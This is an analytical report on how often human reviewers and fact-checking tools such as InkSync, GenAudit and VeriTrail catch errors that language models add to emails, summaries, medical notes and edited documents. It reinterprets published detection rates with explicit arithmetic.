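| Method | Books: unsupported claims found | Books: warnings that were correct | News: unsupported claims found | News: warnings that were correct |
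|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops at the first negative verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| 15 most similar passages | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |

The choice of setting depends on how much time the reviewer has. The rates for the news articles imply that about a quarter of the claims were unsupported. A report with 300 claims and the same share of unsupported ones would contain about 74 of them:

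| Setting | Claims with a warning | Of these, unsupported | Unsupported claims without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first negative verdict | 120 | 66 | 8 |
| Stops after three in a row | 49 | 41 | 33 |

With the first setting, the reviewer would check 120 claims instead of 300. At 44 seconds each, that would take about 1.5 hours instead of 3.7, and eight unsupported claims would remain. With the second setting, checking would take just over half an hour, but 33 unsupported claims would remain.

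These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better. Even with a better model, VeriTrail would label a wrong price as fully supported if the brochure gave that price. It would also still need all the intermediate texts, and one of the two datasets averaged more than 100,000 pieces of text per process. An ordinary editor doesn't have the intermediate texts, because the steps that produce them happen before the author sees a suggestion. Microsoft says VeriTrail is for research only and not commercially available.

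### Checking facts on the open web

Often a marked passage has no known source because the model wrote it from what it learned in training. The reviewer then has to find reliable evidence before comparing the passage with it.

In 2023, Laban and colleagues wanted to count the factual errors in 192 emails from their first user study, so they asked GPT-4 to list them and then reviewed the list by hand. They confirmed only about one in five, for a total of 75 errors, so GPT-4 must have listed around 375. They reviewed only the list, so they don't know how many errors GPT-4 missed.

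Some of the disagreement was probably about what counts as an error. For example, a recommendation of escargot to a family with children aged six to ten was confirmed as an error because few children that age like snails. A reviewer would need to tell an automatic checker whether to report such cases.

In a larger and more recent test, DeVerna and Yan (2025) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*). Without help, the models performed poorly. Versions that reason at length before answering were hardly better, and web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's own articles are on the web.

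When the researchers gave the models access to a collection of PolitiFact's summaries, the models' macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the different ratings, more than tripled, rising by 233% on average. Because F1 can't exceed 1, a typical score without the summaries must have been about 0.3 at most.

Political claims are harder to check than most facts in an email to a customer, because they are often partly true and people disagree about them. A fact such as a museum's opening hours is usually on the museum's website. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones probably search better. But the improvement depended on summaries by people who had already investigated the claims, and no such summaries exist for a sentence that a model has just written.

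An organisation that often writes about the same subjects can do some of this work in advance. The travel agency could keep a list of prices, opening hours and safety rules that its staff have checked, with the date of each check. A model would then only have to compare the marked passages with the list, and the colleague could check the claims that the list doesn't cover.

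## How many machine-introduced errors reviewers catch

To measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, researchers need to know where the errors are. Laban and colleagues therefore deliberately made GPT-4 suggest false statements. In their first user study, where the model worked normally, they confirmed only 22 major errors in 192 emails, so most reviewers of such emails would have had no major errors to find.

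### InkSync's second study

The 35 participants, mainly knowledge workers in the United States, each spent about 20 minutes on three tasks and a short survey:

1. They adapted a travel agency's email template to a customer and a destination. A chat suggested edits, but InkSync gave no help with checking them.
2. They adapted another template. This time InkSync warned them when a suggestion added new information, and they could use the "Verify" button.
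3. They audited an email that a participant had edited in one of the first two tasks.

The customers included a student on a budget and a retired person with limited mobility. Laban and colleagues chose Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia as the destinations because participants would probably know little about them and have to rely on the model.

InkSync alternated between two sets of instructions for GPT-4. One was the normal set, and the other told the model to introduce subtle factual errors and gave examples of major errors from the first study. The researchers checked by hand that the altered instructions worked. About half of the suggestions were false, as planned:

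| Average per participant | Without help | With warnings and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the chat | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Verifications started | 0 | 2.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

For the audit, the researchers picked emails with at least five accepted edits, some accurate and some inaccurate. Participants had five minutes to judge all the model's text, and an inaccurate edit counted as detected only if they marked it "Incorrect".

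The best results came from emails that had warnings and verification during writing and an audit afterwards. Together, the two stages prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits.

### What the 73% means

Laban and colleagues write in their introduction that auditing can help identify "up to 73% of inaccurate edits". A reader could easily take this as the audit's own catch rate, but it includes the errors that authors had already kept out of the email. Suppose the model makes 100 false suggestions to the travel agency's staff:

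| Stage | False suggestions still undetected in the emails |
|---|---|
| Authors write without help | 77 |
| Authors write with warnings and verification | 57 |
| Reviewers then audit those emails | 27 |

In this example, the audit catches 30 of the 57 errors that reach it. More exactly, let $p$ be the share of false suggestions that authors keep out and $a$ the share of the remaining ones that reviewers detect. The combined share is then

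$$Y = p + (1-p)\,a$$

and the audit's own share is

$$a = \frac{Y-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.73-0.435}{1-0.435} \approx 0.52$$

The 52% is an inference from the published percentages, not a direct measurement. It assumes that the people who wrote the audited emails kept out the same share of false suggestions as everyone else in the second task. They probably kept out a smaller share, because writers in that task received 6.2 suggestions on average, and someone who accepted at least five had usually turned down very few. If they kept out only 30% of the false suggestions and the 73% refers to their emails, the audit caught 61% of the rest. If they kept out 20%, it caught 66%. The audit probably caught between half and two thirds of the machine-introduced errors in front of the reviewer.

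Some of the audited emails came from authors who had worked without warnings. The combined share for these emails was below 73%, because the emails with both kinds of checking did best. Their authors kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits during writing, so by the same arithmetic, the audit caught less than 65% of those that remained.

The introduction also describes the benefit of verification during writing as a 44% reduction in the number of inaccurate edits accepted. In the researchers' table, that number fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, a 26% reduction. The 44% appears to be the 43.5% of false suggestions that writers kept out with help. But writers kept out 23.4% without help, so only the difference can be a benefit of the warnings and search queries.

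Even that difference is hard to interpret, because authors can dismiss a false suggestion without noticing that it is false. The travel agent might reject a sentence about a restaurant because the email is already too long. The table doesn't show how many accurate suggestions authors dismissed. If they also dismissed 23% of those, the 23.4% would reflect how picky they were rather than how well they spotted errors. Warnings may also have made authors more cautious about all suggestions, including accurate ones.

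The audit figure has a similar gap because it does not count false alarms. A reviewer who marked every passage "Incorrect" would detect 100% of the errors. For the agency, a false alarm might lead the author to delete a good recommendation or spend another minute confirming it.

An error counts as missed if the reviewer runs out of time, chooses "Not Sure" or marks the false statement "Verified". If the reviewer runs out of time, the passage has no verdict and a colleague can still check it. "Not Sure" at least prompts the author to look up the claim or remove it. "Verified" is the most harmful outcome because it gives the author a reason to trust a false statement. The 73% figure doesn't separate these outcomes, so the share of errors that reviewers wrongly approved could be much smaller than the share they missed.

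### How well the result would carry over to other audits

The study had no control group of reviewers who spent the same five minutes on the same emails without highlighting. A second reader would probably have caught some of the errors without it. The search queries may also have helped, whether or not reviewers could see which text came from the model. The experiment shows that an audit with InkSync finds errors that authors let through, but not how much the provenance trace contributes.

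A follow-up study could compare the two groups directly, but it would have to be much larger. If reviewers caught 50% of the errors without highlighting and 65% with it, each group would need to review about 170 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With three errors per email, that means at least 57 audits per group.

InkSync's audit result comes from a much smaller sample. If half of the 35 audited emails came from authors who had warnings, the 73% is based on about 18 audits. With three inaccurate edits in each email, the inferred 52% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Laban and colleagues found that an audit led to significantly fewer errors than verification during writing alone, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance, but its size is much less certain.

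The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants apparently wrote without help first, then with help, and did the audit last. By the second task they had practised with the editor and seen several false suggestions, so they might have let fewer errors through even without the warnings. By the audit, they had good reason to distrust the model. In the final survey, they rated the statement that the system's information was accurate at only 3.2 out of 5.

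The five-minute limit probably lowered the catch rate, since an edit that the reviewer never reached counted as missed. But the limit may not have been strict. Participants made 500 or more verifications in total, or over 14 each on average. Only 2.1 of these took place during writing, which leaves about 12 for the audit. At an average of 44 seconds each, those would take almost nine minutes. Some participants may have had several searches open at once or continued past the limit.

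In the tutorial slides *Human-Centered NLP*, Laban (2024) adds that the team excluded participants who didn't run any verifications. Laban treats this as a sign that they weren't engaged, and advises researchers to expect to exclude 10–20% of participants in such studies. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether a tool works when people use it, but a company also has employees who approve a document without checking anything. If 15% of reviewers did this and the rest caught 52% of the machine-introduced errors, the average would fall to 44%.

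The slides also describe a larger version of the first study, with about 300 editing sessions, whereas the 2023 preprint analysed 192 emails. The share of emails with a major error is 15% in the slides and 12% in the preprint. The team may also have updated the second study before InkSync appeared at the UIST conference in 2024, but the percentages given here for that study are from the preprint.

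The emails were short enough for reviewers to read in full and still have time for searches. Reviewers of a long report would get tired, and they would also need to notice contradictions between distant passages. But a company that takes a report seriously would allow more than five minutes for the audit.

### Checking a summary against its source

GenAudit, a fact-checking tool from 2024, shows a machine-written text next to the document it is based on. It highlights words that the document doesn't support, suggests corrections, and links each sentence to the relevant evidence. InkSync instead highlights all of the model's text. GenAudit's developers tested the same reviewers with and without the highlighting, which gives a closer look at what it contributes.

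Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024), in *GENAUDIT*, asked people to find errors in summaries of BBC news articles. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, and the researchers then had it insert additional errors. The reviewers checked 96 summaries, half of them with GenAudit's help, and had three minutes for each. They found 62.2% of the erroneous words without help and 79.4% with it, a statistically significant difference.

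A model wrote every word of these summaries, so a provenance trace would have highlighted the entire text and the reviewers would have learned nothing new from it. The 62.2% therefore shows roughly what careful people can find when they know a model wrote the whole text and have the source beside it. It is somewhat higher than the 52% inferred for InkSync's audit, where reviewers had to search the web for evidence. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GenAudit counted words and InkSync counted edits. A false statement of ten words weighs ten times as much in the GenAudit result as a wrong number.

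The reviewers were also unusually good, because the researchers tested 23 candidates and kept the four with the best F1 scores. An average employee would probably find less than 62.2% of the errors. The main result again counts only the errors found, not the correct words that reviewers wrongly marked.

In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues ran GenAudit itself on summaries by eight models. It highlighted about 40% of the erroneous words, and 95% of the words it highlighted were wrong. It worked best on news articles, the kind of text used in the test with reviewers. There it found 55% of the erroneous words, compared with 44% for conversations between doctors and patients and 23% for Reddit posts.

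These numbers give a rough idea of whether the reviewers relied too much on the highlighting. If they had accepted GenAudit's marks and stopped reading, they would have found about 55% of the erroneous words, less than without help. If they had accepted the marks and also found 62.2% of the remaining erroneous words themselves, they would have reached

$$0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.622 \approx 0.83$$

The reviewers actually caught 79.4% of the inserted errors, which is close to this estimate, so they apparently kept checking the text that GenAudit hadn't highlighted. The estimate is uncertain because GenAudit may find more or fewer of the inserted errors than of natural ones. Less careful reviewers might have checked only the highlighted text.

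As with VeriTrail, finding more errors means accepting more false alarms. Krishna and colleagues developed a setting that raised the share of erroneous words found from 40% to 60%, but the share of highlighted words that were wrong fell from 95% to 40%. In a 1,000-word text with 40 erroneous words, the normal setting would highlight about 17 words, 16 of them wrong. The more sensitive setting would highlight about 60, 24 of them wrong. Checking the 43 extra words takes little time when the source is on the same screen, but would take much longer if each highlighted claim required a new web search.

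The models in this experiment are now old, and a current model would probably be better at finding unsupported statements. It is less clear whether people would still read the rest of the text carefully, since a tool that is nearly always right gives them less reason to.

### Trusting a wrong suggestion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. A particularly clear experiment in medicine used images instead of text, but its participants were experts who had to judge suggestions that were sometimes wrong.

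According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
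|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as those with little experience to give the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong, but they still erred more than half the time. Some radiologists may have rejected the wrong suggestion and then chosen another incorrect rating, so the last column could understate how often they noticed a problem.

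The effect may also be smaller in fact-checking than in the experiment. The radiologists had to make a difficult visual judgement and couldn't look up the answer, whereas a reviewer can check a museum's entry price on its website. Automation bias is more likely to affect whether the reviewer checks the price at all.

InkSync's audit may reduce this danger because it highlights a passage without suggesting whether it is true. Tools that give a verdict, such as the coloured underlines that Xu and colleagues tested, carry more risk because reviewers may skip checking text marked green.

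*Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

### Doctors who review AI drafts

Doctors increasingly review machine-written text as a routine task. AI tools write notes from consultations or draft replies to patients' messages, and the doctor is supposed to correct each draft before signing or sending it. Mistakes can have serious consequences. This review resembles an audit in which the whole text is traced.

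*For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%. This is much better than the results from InkSync and GenAudit. But speech recognition errors are often easier to notice than a language model's, which usually fit the sentence. Speech recognition often produces a word that sounds like the right one but makes no sense in the sentence, so a doctor can notice it without looking anything up.

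The review also covers simulations of newer tools, in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Clinically important errors persisted in the simulated notes. Omissions may have been especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

Surveys can describe reviewers' habits, but they can't measure the share of errors reviewers catch. *Ambient AI in primary care* covers 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write their notes. 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. 41% correct nearly all of the documentation, while 16% correct a tenth or less. Doctors in the last group may have an accurate tool or may be missing most of its mistakes, and we can't tell which from their answers. About half of the doctors considered the errors insignificant or minor, but they could judge only the errors they noticed.

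Research on replies to patients has the same problem. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In pilot projects with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Researchers commonly measured how much of the text clinicians changed and how long the messages were.

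These measures show that clinicians edit the drafts before sending them, but not that they correct the mistakes. Suppose a draft tells a patient to take a tablet twice a day when the prescription is for once a day. The doctor removes two polite sentences, adds a greeting and sends the reply. The number of changed words is high, but the dosage is still wrong. Another doctor changes only "twice" to "once", which prevents an overdose but scores close to zero on the same measure.

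To measure what share of errors doctors catch, researchers would need drafts with known mistakes and the patient records that reveal them. They would also have to count correct statements that doctors changed for no reason. Otherwise, a doctor who rewrites every draft from scratch would seem to be the best reviewer, even though the tool would save no time.

### Why the results differ so much

The experiments produced shares from about 20% to almost 90%:

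| Situation | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InkSync: author without help | False suggestions kept out | 23.4% |
| InkSync: author with warnings and verification | False suggestions kept out | 43.5% |
| InkSync: audit after warnings and verification | False edits detected, inferred | About 52% |
| GenAudit: reviewer without help | Erroneous words found | 62.2% |
| GenAudit: reviewer with help | Erroneous words found | 79.4% |
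| Radiologists with a wrong suggestion | Correct ratings | 19.8–45.5% |
| Human review of speech-recognition notes | Fall in clinically significant errors | 88% |

The rates vary partly because people had different tasks. Participants writing with InkSync had five minutes to produce a good email, and checking facts took time away from that. The reviewers in the audit and in the GenAudit experiment had no task besides checking. This alone could explain much of the difference between 23.4% and the higher figures, and it is a good argument for making the audit a separate step with its own time.

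Access to the source probably matters just as much. GenAudit's reviewers had the right article in front of them, and a doctor who has just seen a patient remembers much of the conversation and can check the notes against it. InkSync's reviewers first had to find a reliable page about Madagascar. A travel agency that gives reviewers the price list and brochures the author used should therefore get better results than InkSync's, at least for the facts those documents contain.

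Experts recognise some false statements immediately and have a better idea of which others to doubt. For example, an employee who has been to Iguazu Falls may reject the swimming advice without a search. InkSync's participants had little chance to use such knowledge because the researchers had chosen unfamiliar destinations. But the radiologists' results suggest that expertise alone is not enough, especially when the reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion.

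Errors also differ in how suspicious they look. More people would doubt that sushi was invented in New York than would doubt a museum closing time that is wrong by half an hour. Both experiments with text used errors that a model had made on purpose, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Accidental errors often arise because something similar is true. For example, a model may give opening hours that were correct until last year, and a reviewer may then find an old web page that confirms them.

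Finally, reviewers adjust to how often the machine is wrong. About half of the suggestions in InkSync's study were false. If only one passage in a hundred is false, a reviewer may check dozens in a row without finding an error. That reviewer has good reason to expect the next passage to be correct and is likely to spend less than 44 seconds on it. The 2023 result could therefore be too optimistic for today's models, although better models can also help with the search for evidence.

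## Errors that the marks do not point to

InkSync's reviewers had to judge only the model's text, and the researchers counted only the errors in it. But any false sentence can mislead the customer who receives the email, whoever wrote it. For a reviewer who checks only the marked passages, the share of all errors caught is

$$W = c \times e \times r$$

where $c$ is trace coverage, $e$ is the share of errors in traced text that the reviewer gets round to examining, and $r$ is the chance that the reviewer recognises an error after examining it.

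InkSync's audit measured $e$ and $r$ only together, and the published percentages imply a product of about 0.52. A reviewer who examines 80% of the marked errors and recognises 65% of those reaches 0.52. So does one who examines all of them and recognises about half. The study did not measure trace coverage. If it were 0.7, the reviewer would catch

$$0.7 \times 0.52 \approx 0.36$$

or 36% of all errors. In a long report with 100 errors, 64 would remain, 34 of them in marked text and 30 elsewhere. More time or better search tools could help with the 34 but not with the 30.

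### Errors the author makes

InkSync's first study shows that writers also make errors without a model's help. Its 52 participants each adapted three email templates for a fictional travel agency, with about five minutes per email and a different set of tools each time. Laban and colleagues checked the emails for three kinds of error: overselling, false statements about the destination, and suggestions that didn't suit the customer.

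| Tools | Emails | Major errors | Minor errors | Could a trace record accepted edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Background corrections of grammar and tone | 32 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Chat with plain-text answers only | 29 | 5 | 6 | No |
| Comments and brainstorming on a selected passage | 32 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Chat that suggests edits | 30 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| All tools that suggest edits | 35 | 3 | 8 | Yes |

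All three major errors in the manually edited emails were false statements about the destination, which a fact-check should find. A provenance audit would have found none of them, because the emails contained no model text to mark.

Major errors appeared in 14.8% of the emails written with a conversational tool (the last four rows) and in 6% of the others. The counts are small, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

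They are also too small to show how high trace coverage is. Suppose that people with a conversational tool make as many major errors of their own as people with no tools, 3 in every 34 emails. About 11 of the 18 major errors in the last four rows' 126 emails would then be the writers' own. The model would have introduced the other seven, so coverage could be at most 38%. But with only three errors in 34 emails, the true rate for manual editing could be anywhere from about 3% to 23%. Coverage could be as high as 79% if the rate is 3%, while at 23% the writers' own errors would account for all 18.

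The assumption is also doubtful, because people using a chatbot probably add fewer facts from memory and so make fewer errors of their own, which would raise coverage.

Laban and colleagues call their counts a lower bound because GPT-4, which listed the possible errors, may have missed some, but they expect it to have missed about the same number in every condition. However, GPT-4 also wrote the suggestions, and a model that treats the claim that visitors are allowed to swim at Iguazu Falls as true is unlikely to list it as an error. If GPT-4 missed more of its own errors than of the participants' errors, the marks' true coverage would be higher than the counts suggest.

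The study does establish that coverage was below 100%, since some errors appeared where no model had written anything.

### Model text without a mark

The participants whose chat gave only plain-text answers had to put its ideas into the email by hand, and they had to retype anything over 50 characters because the editor blocked longer pastes. Their 29 emails contained five major errors. Some of these probably came from the model, but a trace of accepted edits would have attributed all five to the participants.

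Eight of the study's 22 major errors, including the three in the manual emails, were in emails without any accepted edits. Coverage across the whole study therefore could not exceed 14 in 22, or 64%. This limit depends on how the researchers assigned the tools, and it would be higher in an office where everyone used the built-in chat.

Text that the editor did record can still lose its label later, for example when the author rewords or moves it. Coverage by text that still has its mark is therefore itself a product:

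$$c = m \times k \times l$$

Here $m$ is the share of all errors that a model introduced, $k$ is the share of those that the software recorded, and $l$ is the share of the recorded ones that still have a label in the final version. Even fairly good values, such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, give a coverage of only 0.70. Better software can raise $k$ and $l$, but $m$ depends on the people writing and on the model. Models should introduce fewer errors as they improve. If authors' own errors don't decline at the same rate, $m$ will fall, and an audit of the model's text will catch a smaller share of all errors, although there will be fewer errors in total.

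### Deleted and missing text

Marks attach to characters in the final text, so a deletion leaves nothing to mark. Suppose the travel agent writes "The hotel pool is open all summer, except on Mondays" and asks the model to shorten the email. The model removes the last three words, and the agent accepts the edit. The agent wrote all the remaining words, so InkSync's audit view would not highlight the sentence, even though it is now wrong.

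Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much content models lose or distort when people hand them long editing jobs. (Laban also led the InkSync study.) Their test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields of work, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles. It doesn't need a human to write the correct answers, because every task has an inverse:

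1. A model receives a document and an instruction, for example to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives the result and the opposite instruction, to merge the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program written for that field breaks the original and the returned document into parts and compares them. For a recipe, it compares ingredients, steps and tips, and ignores harmless differences such as 0.2 kg for 200 g.
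4. The next task starts from the returned document, errors included. After ten such round trips, the model has edited the document 20 times.

A perfect model would return the original every time. The 19 models in the test lost or distorted half of the content on average. The three strongest lost about 25%:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one sudden drop of 10 points or more |
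|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The damage was worse in longer documents. GPT 5.4 finished with 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for documents of about 10,000.

The researchers separated deletion from alteration by counting the parts of each document before and after. If a recipe with 20 ingredients comes back with 18 and scores 70% overall, deletion accounts for 10 of the 30 lost points and alteration for the other 20. They could do this for 38 of the 52 fields. Deletion explained 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. If the same shares held in all 52 fields, six or seven points of Opus's 26.9-point loss would come from deletion and about 20 from alteration.

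The count probably understates deletion. A recipe that loses the butter and gains an invented ingredient still has 20 ingredients, so the method counts the whole loss as alteration. It also counts a sentence that loses "except on Mondays" as altered. When the researchers sorted individual failures by type in a separate analysis, deletion made up 35% overall and 28% for Opus.

When errors shift from deletion to alteration, the trace covers more of them, because the editor can mark an altered number as model text. The altered number may still be hard to find. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined a deployed AI agent that copies flight data into tables. After its developers had fixed an earlier problem with invented tables, 25 of 943 answers with a table still contained a wrong identifier among otherwise real rows, mostly in large tables. Counting the rows would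 not reveal such an error, and if the whole table is marked as model text, the marks do not distinguish the wrong flight number from the correct ones.

DELEGATE-52 sets harsher conditions than most office work. Microsoft Research's clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), calls it a stress test with limited human checking between steps, and adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. The researchers' own simple set-up with tools worsened results by an average of six points across four models.

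How much information a model loses also depends on the task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models only had to pass information on without changing its content, and at least 97.3% of the tested facts were still recoverable after six steps. A model that reorganises a ledger has many more opportunities to lose information.

The models tested in DELEGATE-52 are also no longer the newest, and nobody appears to have published results for their successors. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so newer models probably lose less, but it is unclear how much of their remaining loss is deletion.

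An *omission* is harder to find than a deletion because the missing information was never in the document. If the model writes a paragraph about travelling to Jordan and doesn't mention that the customer needs a visa, every marked sentence can be true, and no earlier version contains the warning.

Automatic reviewers have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written medical notes, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models reviewed an answer key with deliberate mistakes. A single model caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times more often than missing ones. Chen and colleagues explain that a reviewer can only ask about things it can name, so it would have to list everything that belongs there before it could confirm that nothing is missing. A travel agency could write such a list for its emails, covering topics such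 as visas, vaccinations and accessibility, but nobody may know the full list for a research report.

### Correct edits that make other sentences false

Suppose the customer shortens the trip from seven nights to four, and the agent asks the model to update the email. The model changes "seven nights" to "four nights" in the booking details. A reviewer checks the marked "four" against the booking and correctly labels it "Verified". But further down, the agent had written "You'll have a whole week to explore", which was true until the model's edit. That sentence has no mark, and its error isn't machine-introduced because the agent wrote the false words.

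Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, tested how often models update such sentences themselves. The test uses artificial research papers, so that the researcher knows exactly which sentences depend on which facts. In one of them, the model has to change the size of a collection from 215 documents to 80. Other sentences then need to change too:

| Kind of sentence | Example | Share of dependent sentences in the test |
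|---|---|---|
| Repeats the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 65% |
| Uses the standard description | "medium-scale" | 12% |
| Uses a known paraphrase | "of intermediate scope" | 9% |
| Describes the fact freely | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 14% |

The models corrected nearly all sentences of the first two kinds. For the other two kinds, the five systems corrected between 14.8% and 70.5% of sentences, and the best system used Anthropic's Opus model. Each edit affected about 3.8 of these harder sentences on average, so the best system left about one false sentence per edit and the weakest left more than three.

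Asking Opus to write a short plan before editing lowered its score from 70.5% to 55.5%. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left out some of the affected sentences or made the model too cautious, but did not test either explanation.

The artificial papers may contain more such dependencies than real ones, so Kruthof also had a model search 199 real papers from April 2026 that presented benchmarks or datasets for language technology. In 74 of them (37.2%), it found at least one passage where a number supported a description such as "large-scale" or "near-perfect". These descriptions weren't necessarily wrong, but they could become false after a change elsewhere in the paper. Kruthof doesn't claim that the result applies to other fields, though travel emails with dates, durations and prices presumably have similar dependencies.

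The scoring was slightly too strict because it gave no credit when a model correctly deleted an outdated sentence. Counting those cases as successes would raise the best score to 74.4%.

Authors who change a number by hand also forget to update the sentences that depend on it. They may forget less often in text they have just written, because they remember what else they wrote about the number. An author who delegates the change may never reread the rest of the text. Neither kind of mistake appears under the model's marks, so both lower trace coverage.

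### Do marks draw attention away from the rest?

The formula so far assumes that a reviewer catches nothing outside the marked passages. Most reviewers will read the whole email and notice some errors in the rest. If they catch a share $u$ of the errors outside traced text, the total becomes

$$W = c \times e \times r + (1-c) \times u$$

With the earlier values and $u$ at 20%, the reviewer would catch 42% of all errors instead of 36%. But marks could reduce $u$ if reviewers assume unmarked sentences are safe.

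Misinformation researchers describe a similar reaction, the *implied truth effect*, in which people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning. According to research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after people learn how the labelling works. A short training session might therefore not stop reviewers from trusting unmarked text.

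The evidence on AI labels is mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of images on social media, found that participants were more likely to believe misleading claims paired with human-made images when other images had AI labels. It notes that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for labels on headlines, and suggests that people may react differently to images and text. The headline result is closer to a document audit. But participants in both studies judged separate posts or headlines, whereas a reviewer reads marked and unmarked sentences in the same paragraph.

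Labels can also make readers more suspicious of the marked text, which would help an audit. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this effect in a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated. Some earlier experiments found no effect. In one experiment with Airbnb profiles, which the paper on face evaluation also describes, an AI label lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, much as a partly highlighted document mixes human and AI text.

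Research on X-rays is more relevant to the problem of attention, because the reader has to search a single image. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) describes a 1993 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, in which trainee radiologists looked briefly at chest X-rays with a circle around one region. They became better at recognising tumours inside the circle and worse at finding those outside it. In another experiment, people missed twice as many targets with the wrong place highlighted as with no highlighting.

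Showing the marks later may prevent this. The same paper reports that highlighting had little effect when it appeared only after the radiologist had interpreted the image, but that performance suffered when the image and highlighting appeared together. An audit view could likewise show the plain document first and add the marks after the reviewer has read it once. The extra reading would take little time for an email, but perhaps an hour for a long report.

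The harm is less clear with text. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) summarises several studies. Students remembered highlighted passages better than the rest, and badly chosen highlights impaired their comprehension. But people who labelled privacy policies worked faster when software highlighted the relevant paragraphs, and were just as accurate. GenAudit's reviewers also apparently kept checking the words the tool hadn't highlighted, although they were a carefully selected group.

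None of these experiments tested provenance marks. InkSync's second study couldn't detect a loss of attention either, because it counted only errors in the model's text. Still, it is possible to work out how large the loss would have to be. If marks raise the catch rate in traced text by $g$ and lower it elsewhere by $d$, they help overall as long as

$$c \times g > (1-c) \times d$$

Suppose marks raise the catch rate in traced text from 40% to 52%, so $g$ is 12 points. With coverage of 0.7, marks would do more harm than good only if the catch rate elsewhere fell by more than 28 points. With coverage of 0.5, that threshold drops to 12 points. The risk of net harm is therefore greatest where authors write most of the document themselves or often use an outside chatbot.

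### How to reach the remaining errors

One remedy is to show the reviewer what the model removed. DraftMarks already does this with crumpled tape and residual glue, and Reactant's history contains the deleted text. Showing every deletion would overwhelm the reviewer, since authors and models constantly remove words for style. A tool could instead flag only the edits whose new wording could be false when the old wording was true, such as the deletion of "except on Mondays", but nobody has tested such a flag.

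The reviewer's software must also be able to read the deletions. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) examined 6,462 Word files and found tracked changes in 40. The researchers' earlier scans had missed all of these changes because Word stores deleted text in a separate element that two common reading routines skip. An AI agent that received the document through such a routine would see only the shortened sentence about the pool, even if the author had left the tracked deletion in the file.

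A correct edit can make other sentences in the document false, and catching those sentences needs another kind of check. Kruthof recommends pairing the editing model with software that looks for dependent sentences, with a record of which sentences depend on which facts, or with human review. When the model changes "seven nights" to "four nights", the editor could list every other sentence about the length of the stay and ask the agent to confirm each one. Simple search would find many of them. In a second version of Kruthof's test, which included the easy cases, find-and-replace corrected 75% of dependent sentences and a small model, GPT-5 mini, corrected 90%. But search would miss "a whole week to explore", and the results with Opus's plans suggest that models also have trouble listing everything an edit affects.

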